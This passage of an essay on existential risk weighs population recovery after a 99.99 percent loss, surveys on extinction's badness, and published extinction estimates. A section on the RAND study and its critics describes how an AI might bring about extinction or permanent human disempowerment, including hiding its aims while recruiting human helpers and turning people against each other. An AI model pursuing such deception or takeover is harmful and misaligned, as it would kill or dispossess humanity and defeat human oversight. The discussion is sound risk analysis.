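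If every woman raised four children to adulthood, the population would double each generation. The 830,000 survivors would need a little over 13 doublings to return to their original number, which would take about 370 years at 28 years per generation. With three surviving children per woman it would take 640 years, and with 2.1 it would take more than 5,000. With 1.66, the American figure for 2020, the population would shrink to about 130,000 in ten generations. So whether it grows back depends on how many children the survivors want and how many of those children live.

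### The long-term value ratio

Parfit's case for treating extinction as far worse than a 99 percent loss depends on the survivors' descendants having roughly the future we would have had. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023; later version in *Essays on Longtermism*, Oxford University Press, 2025), the economists Alexandrie and Eden test that assumption against standard models of population. They accept, for the sake of argument, that every good life counts equally whenever it is lived and that most lives are still to come.

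Their measure compares what a disaster does to future numbers with what it does to present ones. They imagine governments that care only about people now alive and divide a fixed budget among several risks. Each extra dollar spent on a risk lowers its probability by less than the dollar before. The governments do best when the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same expected number of present lives, since otherwise they could gain by moving money from one risk to another. Let r be the amount by which the last dollar lowers the probability of a disaster, and ΔU the share of present lives that the disaster would take. Then, for every risk,

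**r × ΔU = λ**

where λ is the same number throughout. Now a donor comes along who cares equally about all generations and has only a little money. An extra dollar from this donor is worth r × ΔW, where ΔW is the share of all present and future lives that the disaster would prevent or cut short. Since r equals λ ÷ ΔU, the value of the dollar is

**λ × (ΔW ÷ ΔU)**

Alexandrie and Eden call ΔW ÷ ΔU the long-term value ratio. It is roughly the share of future lives lost divided by the share of present lives lost.

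Suppose that the last million dollars spent on each risk saves ten present lives on average. Spending it on extinction would then lower the probability of extinction by 1.2 in a billion. Spending it on a disaster that kills half of humanity would lower that disaster's probability by 2.4 in a billion, because only half as many people would die. If the population then stayed at half its size permanently, either choice would save the same share of the future on average (2.4 × ½ = 1.2). If the population grew back in a century or two, preventing the smaller disaster would save almost none of the future.

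The ratio is therefore 1 for extinction, which takes all present lives and all future ones. It is below 1 for any disaster from which the population at least partly recovers, and it approaches 0 when recovery is complete and a long future follows. It can also exceed 1. A disaster that killed 10 percent of people and left all later generations 20 percent smaller would have a ratio of 2. (In the summary that Alexandrie posted on the EA Forum, one sentence has this the wrong way round and puts the ratio above 1 when there is recovery.)

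The ratio can barely exceed 1 for a near-total loss, because no catastrophe can destroy more than the whole future. For a 99.99 percent loss, its maximum is 1 ÷ 0.9999, or about 1.0001. The only question is how far below 1 the ratio falls.

The ratio is a reliable guide to spending only if governments have already divided their money sensibly, which is doubtful. If they spend almost nothing on the worst risks, the first dollars spent there may do far more good than the ratio implies. Spending also rarely targets disasters of only one size. A stockpile of protective equipment, for example, helps against both mild epidemics and civilization-ending ones. These problems don't affect the ratio's use as a measure of how lasting a disaster's damage is.

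### Three models of fertility

Alexandrie and Eden first consider disasters that kill people but leave everything else intact, as a pandemic might. If half of all people died, each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines, so wages would rise, as they did after the Black Death. The three models differ on what the survivors would do with their higher wages.

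In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. When there are fewer people, each has more land and income, and people with more income raise more children. The population therefore grows until the land is full again, and the ratio is below 1.

In the social-norms model, people aim for the family size their culture considers normal and pay little attention to wages. A population that was stable before the disaster would be stable after it, at half its former size. The ratio is 1 for a disaster of any severity.

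The Barro-Becker model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. A parent's welfare u depends on consumption c, the number of children n and the welfare u′ that each child can expect:

**u = c<sup>σ</sup> + α n<sup>1−ε</sup> u′**

The parent has a wage w and inherited capital k, which earns interest at the rate i, and has to cover everything out of those:

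**w + (1 + i)k = c + n(a + bw) + nk′**

Each child requires an amount of goods a, a share b of the parent's working time, and an inheritance k′. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, b is 16 percent. If a disaster raised wages, parents could afford more children, but each child would cost them more in lost earnings.

When Alexandrie and Eden ran this model with standard values and a stable starting population, the population partly recovered if the disaster killed less than about 13 percent of people. After larger disasters it fell further, because the cost of time outweighed the extra income. The ratio of eventual to initial loss was highest, nearly 2.4, when about 35 percent of people died, so the population settled more than 80 percent below its old level. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this shows only that a ratio above 1 is possible.

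The model also covers disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and wrecked half the buildings and machines, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Economists usually assume that half the workers with half the machines make half the goods (constant returns to scale), so wages would not change and parents would have no economic reason to change the size of their families. The population would stay at half its former size, with a ratio of 1. This result does not depend on the exact values in the model.

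| Model | Disaster that kills people only | Disaster that destroys people and capital alike |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Numbers return; ratio below 1 | Numbers return if the land recovers; otherwise ratio 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Partial return after losses below 13%, further decline after larger ones | No return; ratio 1 |
| Social norms | No return; ratio 1 | No return; ratio 1 |

Alexandrie and Eden expect asteroids and wars to do proportional damage, and pandemics to have a long-run effect that could be larger or smaller than one would expect from the death toll. An impact would destroy buildings and machines, but in the Malthusian model a proportional loss of people and capital is permanent only if natural resources shrink as well, as Alexandrie explains in the forum summary. Most farmland would still be there after an impact winter, so each survivor would have plenty of land, and in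 that model the population would grow.

Alexandrie and Eden get a strange result when they apply this to charity. Saving a life with malaria bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the person saved an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the population never adjusts, $100 spent this way makes every future generation larger by a tiny fraction. With an estimated 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, that comes to 275 billion extra lives, about a thousand times the estimate for $100 spent on preventing engineered pandemics. They do not ask anyone to take this figure literally. I think it mostly casts doubt on the idea that one life saved now could enlarge every generation for millions of years.

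### Whether low fertility would outlast a catastrophe

Alexandrie and Eden point out that most economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern societies, where fertility fell as incomes rose. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) report that two thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace their own generation. They project that if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with about 120 billion so far. Yearly births would fall from around 140 million now to below 10 million by 2445.

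Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records where average lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9 in some generation born in 1950 or later. The average has not risen above 2 again in any of them. They cite a forecast in which world fertility has a 90 percent chance of staying below replacement until 2300, and they know of no force that would push it back up to 2.

They also explain why a small population is easier to wipe out. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people it threatens, but a smaller population has less money to pay for it. A 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion people raises more than a 50 percent tax on 10 million equally rich people. If 830,000 survivors were as productive as people are now, they would have to give up everything they produced to raise as much as a 0.01 percent tax on today's population would.

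In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a review of the pair's later book, Karpf objects that they dismiss the possibility that future generations might want more children. That is a little unfair, because the 27 countries are evidence on this point. But the evidence covers only a few decades in societies with schools, pensions and reliable contraception, and a catastrophe could remove all three.

Another objection is that if some families or religious groups have more children and pass on the habit, they should eventually make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility in these groups has been falling too, and that many of their children leave. One study they cite found that differences in fertility between groups raise the overall rate by only about 4 percent in low-fertility countries. Another found that a persistently fertile minority would need about seven centuries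 to have a major effect on world population.

Seven centuries is a long time for today's governments, but the survivors of a 99.99 percent loss would need even longer to grow back at 1 percent a year. Isolation would also greatly weaken the reply, because children cannot join a larger, less fertile society if none is within reach. Regrowth, like survival, needs only one group to succeed. If 799 of 800 isolated groups dwindled and the other, with 1,000 people, grew by 1 percent a year, it would number about 145,000 after 500 years and more than 8 billion after 1,600.

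Pinsent's *Population After a Catastrophe* compares three approaches to predicting fertility after a disaster. Pinsent rejects the first, that natural limits govern population size, because Canada and Australia have abundant resources and low fertility, while Nigeria is poor and has about five children per woman. The second approach is to look at why people have fewer children. A catastrophe would quickly undo the economic causes, such as low child mortality, contraception and pensions, but attitudes to women's work and family size would be "sticky". A woman who had planned on one or two children would not suddenly want five.

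The remaining approach follows the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, and the population booms until birth rates fall too. Pinsent considers a disaster that leaves 1 billion people. If the survivors rebuilt industry quickly, fertility would start lower than it was in 1800 and fall faster, so the boom would be smaller and the population would peak well below the 10 billion now expected. If they did not rebuild, they would take about 2,000 years to return to 8 billion at the medieval growth rate, and many things could go wrong in that time.

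Pinsent also doubts that a world whose population recovered would be as good as ours. High fertility today tends to go with poverty, conflict or narrow roles for women, and an authoritarian government might impose it. Alexandrie and Eden's ratio includes the number of lives but not how good they are, so if Pinsent is right, it understates how bad the disaster would be.

### Farmers with plenty of land

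Pinsent is pessimistic about populations that keep or quickly regain an industrial economy, and 830,000 scattered survivors could do neither. In reply to a reader, Pinsent says that if humanity fell to mere thousands, complex society would fail, fertility would return to ancient levels and the population would grow again.

There are good reasons to expect the population to grow back. Contraceptives would expire within several years, and nobody could manufacture the modern kinds. Without pensions, old people would depend on their children. A farming family can also put a ten-year-old to work, while an office worker has to pay for the child's schooling. The Barro-Becker result depends on children taking parents away from paid jobs, and that cost would be much smaller in a village without wages. The model also omits land, and unused land would be the survivors' main form of wealth.

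Constant returns to scale would also fail. Half of today's workers with half the machines might produce half as much, but an oil refinery could not be scaled down to a ten-thousandth of its size and still be run by a ten-thousandth of its workers. Output per person would collapse, removing most of the conditions in which people now choose small families.

Settlers with spare land have sometimes multiplied very fast. Malthus's example was the United States, where he put the doubling time at 25 years, although some of the growth came from immigration. At that rate, 830,000 people would become 8.3 billion in about 330 years. Survivors could not buy iron tools from Europe, as the settlers could, but they would have more scrap steel than they could use.

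England after the Black Death is a less encouraging case. Despite high wages and spare land, the population took nearly 300 years to return to its old level, growing by about 0.2 percent a year on average. Plague kept coming back, and some economic historians think that good wages also slowed growth by leading many young women to work as servants and marry later, the effect that Barro and Becker describe. At 0.2 percent a year, 830,000 survivors would need about 4,600 years to grow back to 8.3 billion.

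Population growth depends on child deaths as much as births. In most societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a woman who had five might raise fewer than three. Survivors who boiled their water and knew how diseases spread could lose fewer children, though they would probably lose more in the first hungry years after an impact.

The Malthusian model therefore fits a 99.99 percent loss much better than it fits the present, and a 50 percent loss worst of all. If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left industry running, small families would probably remain normal and the population might never return to 8.3 billion. The survivors of a 99.99 percent loss would be far fewer, but their population would be more likely to grow.

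The survivors would not necessarily grow back to today's population. If they grew by 1 percent a year and regained industry after 500 years, they would number about 120 million. A boom as large as the one since 1800, which has multiplied the world's population by eight, would then take them to about 1 billion before fertility fell. Regaining industry early would make another disaster less likely to wipe them out, but it would also end their fast growth sooner.

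### The ratio for a 99.99 percent loss

To estimate the long-term value ratio, suppose that without a disaster the population would stay at 8.3 billion until humanity ended, either 10,000 or 1 million years from now. The share of future lives lost then equals the share of person-years lost.

| What happens to the 830,000 | Ratio if humanity has 10,000 years | Ratio if it has 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
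| Full regrowth at 1% a year | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Full regrowth at 0.05% a year | 0.997 | 0.016 |
| Regrowth at 1% to half the old level | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Regrowth at 1% to a tenth of the old level | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| No regrowth | 1 | 1 |

If the population regrew fully at 1 percent a year, the loss would equal about 825 years of lives at today's numbers. That is about a twelfth of the lives in a 10,000-year future, but less than a thousandth of those in a million-year future. Over a long future, the level at which regrowth stops matters far more than its speed. If the population levelled off at 830 million, a tenth of today's, 90 percent of future lives would be lost.

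Parfit argued that the step from a war that kills 99 percent of people to extinction is worse than the step from peace to that war. Applied to a 99.99 percent loss, this ranking holds if the catastrophe destroys less than about half the value that extinction would. If the population fully regrows and humanity has a long future, the loss is well below half. If the population regrows only to half its old level, the two steps are equally bad. So the ranking can fail even if the survivors are certain to live on and rebuild, because the population may stay below half its old level.

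These ratios assume that the survivors do live on. The invented example of the chain from survival to recovery had a 31.6 percent chance that humanity would lose its future after such a disaster. If that future counts as a total loss, the ratio is 0.316 + 0.684 × R, where R is the ratio when the survivors recover. With full regrowth over a million years it is about 0.32, and with regrowth to half the old level it is 0.66. (This is slightly too high, because some of the 31.6 percent are futures in which farmers live on without industry, possibly in their hundreds of millions.)

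Even without a catastrophe, humanity may not last a million years at full numbers. If Geruso and Spears's projection of 30 billion further births came true, extinction now would prevent fewer than four future lives for each present life it took. Extinction would still be the worst outcome by this measure, but the ratio would be far below the million to one that Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives implies.

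### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 Britons, divided at random among five forms of the question. The 257 given the basic form compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Of these, 213 ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and then said which difference was greater. Only 50 of the 213, or 23 percent, chose the difference between losing 80 percent and losing everyone over the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80 percent. The paper describes people who make this choice as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

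The other versions changed one thing at a time. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told people that survivors would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

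| Version of the question | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long term unless someone brings it up. Among people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version of the question.

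Doubts about recovery could explain part of the pattern. The basic version doesn't say what happens to the surviving 20 percent, and someone who expected them to live in misery from then on could reasonably answer that the first 80 percent of deaths made the greater difference. The wonderful-future version states that humanity returns to its original size, so it removes doubt about regrowth as well as describing a happier world. The researchers chose 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible, and more people would presumably doubt recovery after a loss of 99.99 percent.

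More recent surveys suggest that most people care about more than the deaths. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. Across the three, 66 to 70 percent of people thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Yet when Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

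### If unborn people count for little

Someone who thinks unborn people hardly matter can agree with the majority of those Britons without overlooking anything. On a strict person-affecting view, only people who exist can be victims. A 99.99 percent loss then kills nearly 8.3 billion people, and extinction kills 830,000 more. The difference between peace and the near-total loss is about 10,000 times as great as the difference between that loss and extinction, and whether the population grows back does not affect this comparison.

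Many people seem undecided about the premise that a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about it, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On that view, extinction could be less bad than a near-total loss, because the survivors might have many generations of hungry and sick descendants whose suffering would count morally but whose happiness would not. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, and many philosophers treat it as a reason to reject the view.

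A person-affecting view can still give extinction some special weight. People now alive hope that their grandchildren, their languages and the projects they have joined will outlast them, and extinction would defeat all of those hopes. But a 99.99 percent loss would defeat most of them too, since nearly every family would end and many languages would have no speakers left.

Discounting the future has a similar effect. Parfit, Alexandrie and Eden all give each generation equal weight. If welfare instead counted for 1 percent less each year, and the survivors' numbers grew by 1 percent a year, the growth would only just offset the discount. By the time the population was back to 8.3 billion, each life would count for a ten-thousandth as much as one today. Even with full regrowth, the disaster would destroy 99.9 percent of the discounted value of the future, which makes it almost as bad as extinction.

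If the future is long, the two losses remain far from equal even when unborn people are given a small weight. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the future would matter more than the 8.3 billion people alive now unless each future life counted for less than about a millionth of a present one. With only 30 billion births to come, a weight of a quarter would be low enough for the present to matter more.

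## How likely extinction is judged to be

Someone who gives every future life full weight still has little reason to work on preventing extinction if it is nearly impossible. In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published an argument that extinction would at least be very hard to bring about. The argument concerns artificial intelligence, but much of it applies to other threats because it depends on how many people there are and how widely they are spread.

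### The RAND argument

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, proposed the project and summarised it for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether one could succeed. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

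Vermeer and his colleagues first considered nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to target everybody or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the Chicxulub impact did.

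A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still rated pandemics a plausible extinction threat because they judged that engineered disease could probably kill more than 99.99 percent. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would need another way to reach them.

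Even if an AI made climate change worse, people could still live in some places, if only near the poles. The exception is deliberate warming caused by making very powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat but could not tell how much an AI would contribute to it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

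Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the danger, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

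The RAND team called extinction very hard but possible. They gave no probability and did not conclude that the possibility is remote. Their starting hypothesis was also easy to defend, since it stands until somebody describes a scenario that would conclusively cause extinction. In 1930 nobody could have described a conclusive way to destroy a city with a single bomb, but in 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each.

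### Threats that strike once and threats that persist

The inference from "some people would survive" to "extinction is very unlikely" is strongest for a disaster that happens once, such as an asteroid impact, because the dust settles and conditions improve for anyone who has lived through the winter. Rodriguez's group calculation then applies. Even if most of the hundreds of separate groups failed, it is very unlikely that all of them would.

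A threat that persists is different. Suppose that it destroys each of n groups with probability p in any one year. The chance that no group is left after T years is

**(1 − (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>)<sup>n</sup>**

If each of 800 groups has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, the chance of extinction is practically zero after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 500. It then rises quickly, to 49 percent after 700 years and 97 percent after 1,000. Such a threat would be far milder than the disaster before it, yet it would eventually kill everyone if the survivors never founded new groups.

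The survivors would probably found new villages. If their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, they could add about one village a year for every hundred. The chance of extinction could then be calculated in the same way as the chance that the family lines of a group of women all die out. If the threat destroyed one village in 200 each year, new villages would appear faster than old ones were lost, and an initial 800 villages would almost certainly never all be lost. If it destroyed two in 100 each year, extinction would be certain, though it would take about 670 years.

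Whether humanity survives a persistent threat therefore depends on whether the threat destroys groups faster than they multiply. If it does, a larger starting population only delays extinction. Having 800,000 survivors instead of 80,000 would delay it by about 230 years.

Most natural diseases would die out before killing everyone, because they run out of people to infect in small, isolated groups. Engineered warming might kill everyone, since it could last for thousands of years and would affect every group, however far apart they lived. An adversary that searched for survivors would be more dangerous still, because the groups' chances of survival would be correlated, and having more groups would give little protection.

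Vermeer's point about warheads also depends on there being billions of people. Twelve thousand warheads cannot hit everyone alive today, but there would be 15 for each of 800 villages. An attacker that still had weapons after a 99.99 percent loss would mainly struggle to find the survivors.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, published a month after the RAND report, also argues that an AI would not need to act quickly. Once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the AI could take billions of years if necessary. The AI could also get some people to kill others, as the perpetrators of genocides have done.

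No genocide has come close to killing everyone in the world, but the regimes responsible controlled only part of it, usually for only a few years. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people could not regain control. If that is right, one of RAND's four requirements becomes easier to meet, because an AI that ruled people could make them maintain its machines until it no longer needed their help. If people could still rebel, or if the machines broke down before the AI could do without human workers, the survivors would have a chance to recover.

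### Survival that still loses the future

The RAND team left open what would happen to the survivors. By their test, a world in which 800,000 people survived as farmers and never regained industry would not count as extinction. In the invented example of the chain from survival to recovery, more than half of the danger would therefore remain even if extinction were shown to be unlikely.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction from two other outcomes that discussions of AI often run together with it:

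- **Irreversible civilizational collapse** means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future, although people may still be alive.
- **Permanent human disempowerment** means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic way to regain it. People might be alive and even prosperous.

Irreversible collapse means that survivors never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology, as long as enough capacity remains for a viable future. Permanent disempowerment is closer to Bostrom's world government that can defeat every revolt, with machines in place of the government. It might not involve a disaster. People could gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, and this loss of control would not appear in a death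 toll. By this standard, a 99.99 percent population loss followed by full recovery would be a lesser catastrophe than a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died.

Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree with Vermeer about extinction. Because people live in so many places and circumstances, they think it takes a separate argument to show that a disaster would kill everyone, beyond evidence that AI could cause severe harm. They describe a sequence in which a hazard has its first effects, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a civilization-wide catastrophe follows, and survival or recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. Blocking one reduces the risk only from that route, since other routes may bypass it. They also distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already died out, which is useful when considering a few hundred scattered survivors.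 They do not estimate a probability.

### Published estimates

Intelligence analysts in Britain and the United States use "remote" for a chance of up to about 5 percent. Whether extinction is remote in that sense depends on whose estimate one accepts and what it includes.

The most systematic attempt to estimate the likelihood of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 forecasters were a mix of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so their forecasts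 about AI are now old.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Extinction therefore means a loss of about 99.99994 percent, and a 99.99 percent loss would leave far too many survivors to qualify.

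In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. He put the chance from unaligned AI at one in ten and from engineered pandemics at one in 30. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, compares Ord's estimate with a 2008 survey of risk experts by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which produced a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no overall figure of his own. He judges extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely and considers the risk from dangers that people create much more uncertain.

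In 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported on 17 threats to health in this century. It judged that two of them had "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, which includes the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Dockrill 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because an impact or eruption before 2100 is so unlikely. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and the danger is too uncertain to quantify.

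However, *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission's figures for AI come from the 2022 tournament, so they are not new evidence. By Anderson's account, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and AI specialists put it at 3 percent. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) gives a collective figure of 10 percent for AI, which does not fit Anderson's account. Anderson contrasts the lower figures with that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

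| Estimate | What counts | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, including collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 6% |
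| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% |
| Lancet Commission, 2026, using the 2022 forecasts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.4% (superforecasters) or 3% (AI specialists) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% |

Only the superforecasters' figures for extinction and the AI specialists' 3 percent are remote in the analysts' sense. The experts' overall figure of 6 percent is slightly too high to qualify. A remote chance can still be a large risk, since a 1 percent chance of losing everyone means an expected 83 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War.

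The apparent disagreement between RAND and the Lancet Commission about nuclear war is small. Vermeer thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The median superforecaster agreed, putting the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent, or about 1 in 1,350. The commission was willing to list a threat that unlikely because the consequences would be so great.

### The implied chance of extinction after a catastrophe

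Dividing an estimate for extinction by the matching estimate for catastrophe gives the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The tournament and the 2008 survey both collected forecasts for separate causes. The survey asked about disasters that killed at least a billion people, about 15 percent of humanity at the time.

| Cause | Whose estimate | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
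|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Tournament experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | Tournament experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | 2008 survey | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 2008 survey | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2008 survey | 10% | 2% | 20% |
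| Natural pandemic | 2008 survey | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

These ratios are rough because they compare medians, and the person with the median estimate for catastrophe may not be the one with the median estimate for extinction. The 100 percent ratio for AI in 2008 probably means that the typical respondent thought a hostile superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

Forecasters think a catastrophe caused by AI is several times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear war, which would make sense if they see AI as a persistent threat and nuclear war as one that mostly strikes once. They put the chance of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe at 2 to 10 percent, close to Rodriguez's range of 1 to 10 percent after a 90 percent population loss. Rodriguez is somewhat more optimistic than they are, because a 90 percent loss is much worse than the minimum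 loss the forecasters counted as a catastrophe.

The same division puts a lower limit on the chance of extinction after a 99.99 percent loss. Nearly every route to fewer than 5,000 people would pass through a loss of that size, and every sudden 99.99 percent loss is also a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. Such a loss can therefore be no more likely than a catastrophe, so dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of the loss gives at least 11 percent for the superforecasters and 30 percent for the experts. Rodriguez's estimate appears to lie between those two figures. But the forecasters were considering every cause, including AI, so their minimum is weak evidence about the survivors of an impact.

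Ord's figures allow a similar calculation for asteroids. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid larger than 1 km will hit the Earth in the next century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million, which implies that about 12 percent of such impacts would end humanity's prospects. He intends his figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude, so the true share could be anywhere from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

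### Why the estimates disagree

Writers on extinction agree fairly well about natural threats. The survival record of our genus puts the upper bound on natural extinction risk at roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a caution from Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, that this record doesn't show how natural disasters would interact with the weak points of a modern economy. But even if the bound were ten times higher, natural causes would be a small part of any estimate in the table. Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics make up four fifths of Ord's one in six, and most of the 2008 survey's 19 percent also came from emerging or future technology.

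Nobody has a track record of estimating these dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three obstacles to reliable probabilities: some disasters are too rare to leave much evidence, some are unprecedented, and some would come from several causes acting together. So scholars who start from the same literature can reach very different estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance that an engineered disease would by itself cause extinction extremely low, while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's figures for pandemics and climate change are too high.

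Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord's one in ten for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including futures in which billions of people live on under the control of machines. In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable and reports Ord's figure as a chance of extinction. That figure doesn't measure the same outcome as the tournament's 3 percent. Surveys of AI researchers also combine extinction with other outcomes. In one that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, 38 to 51 percent of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or an equivalently bad outcome", depending on the framing of the question. Business leaders' looser phrases are even harder to interpret. Anderson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really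 badly" with AI, which could include much milder outcomes than extinction.

The estimates also cover different periods. The experts' 3 percent for AI comes to about 0.4 percent a decade if spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, and Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times that. The gap is smaller if the danger is concentrated in the years when people first build very capable systems. Someone who thinks humanity will either get through those years safely or not at all could expect most of the century's risk to fall within one decade.

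Small disagreements about each step of an argument also multiply. Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence from a first hazard to an existential outcome has six transitions. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, would put the overall chance at 1.6 percent. At 70 percent each it would be 12 percent, and at 90 percent each, 53 percent. People who differ only moderately on every step can therefore disagree about whether the risk is "remote". The calculation covers only one route, so anyone who sees several will arrive at a higher total.

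Experts on a risk may overestimate it, because people who believe a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it. Superforecasters don't have that bias, but they earned their reputations on questions that were settled within months or a few years, usually by starting from how often similar things had happened before. That method works poorly for something without precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers had hoped that the two groups would persuade one another, but their views did not converge.

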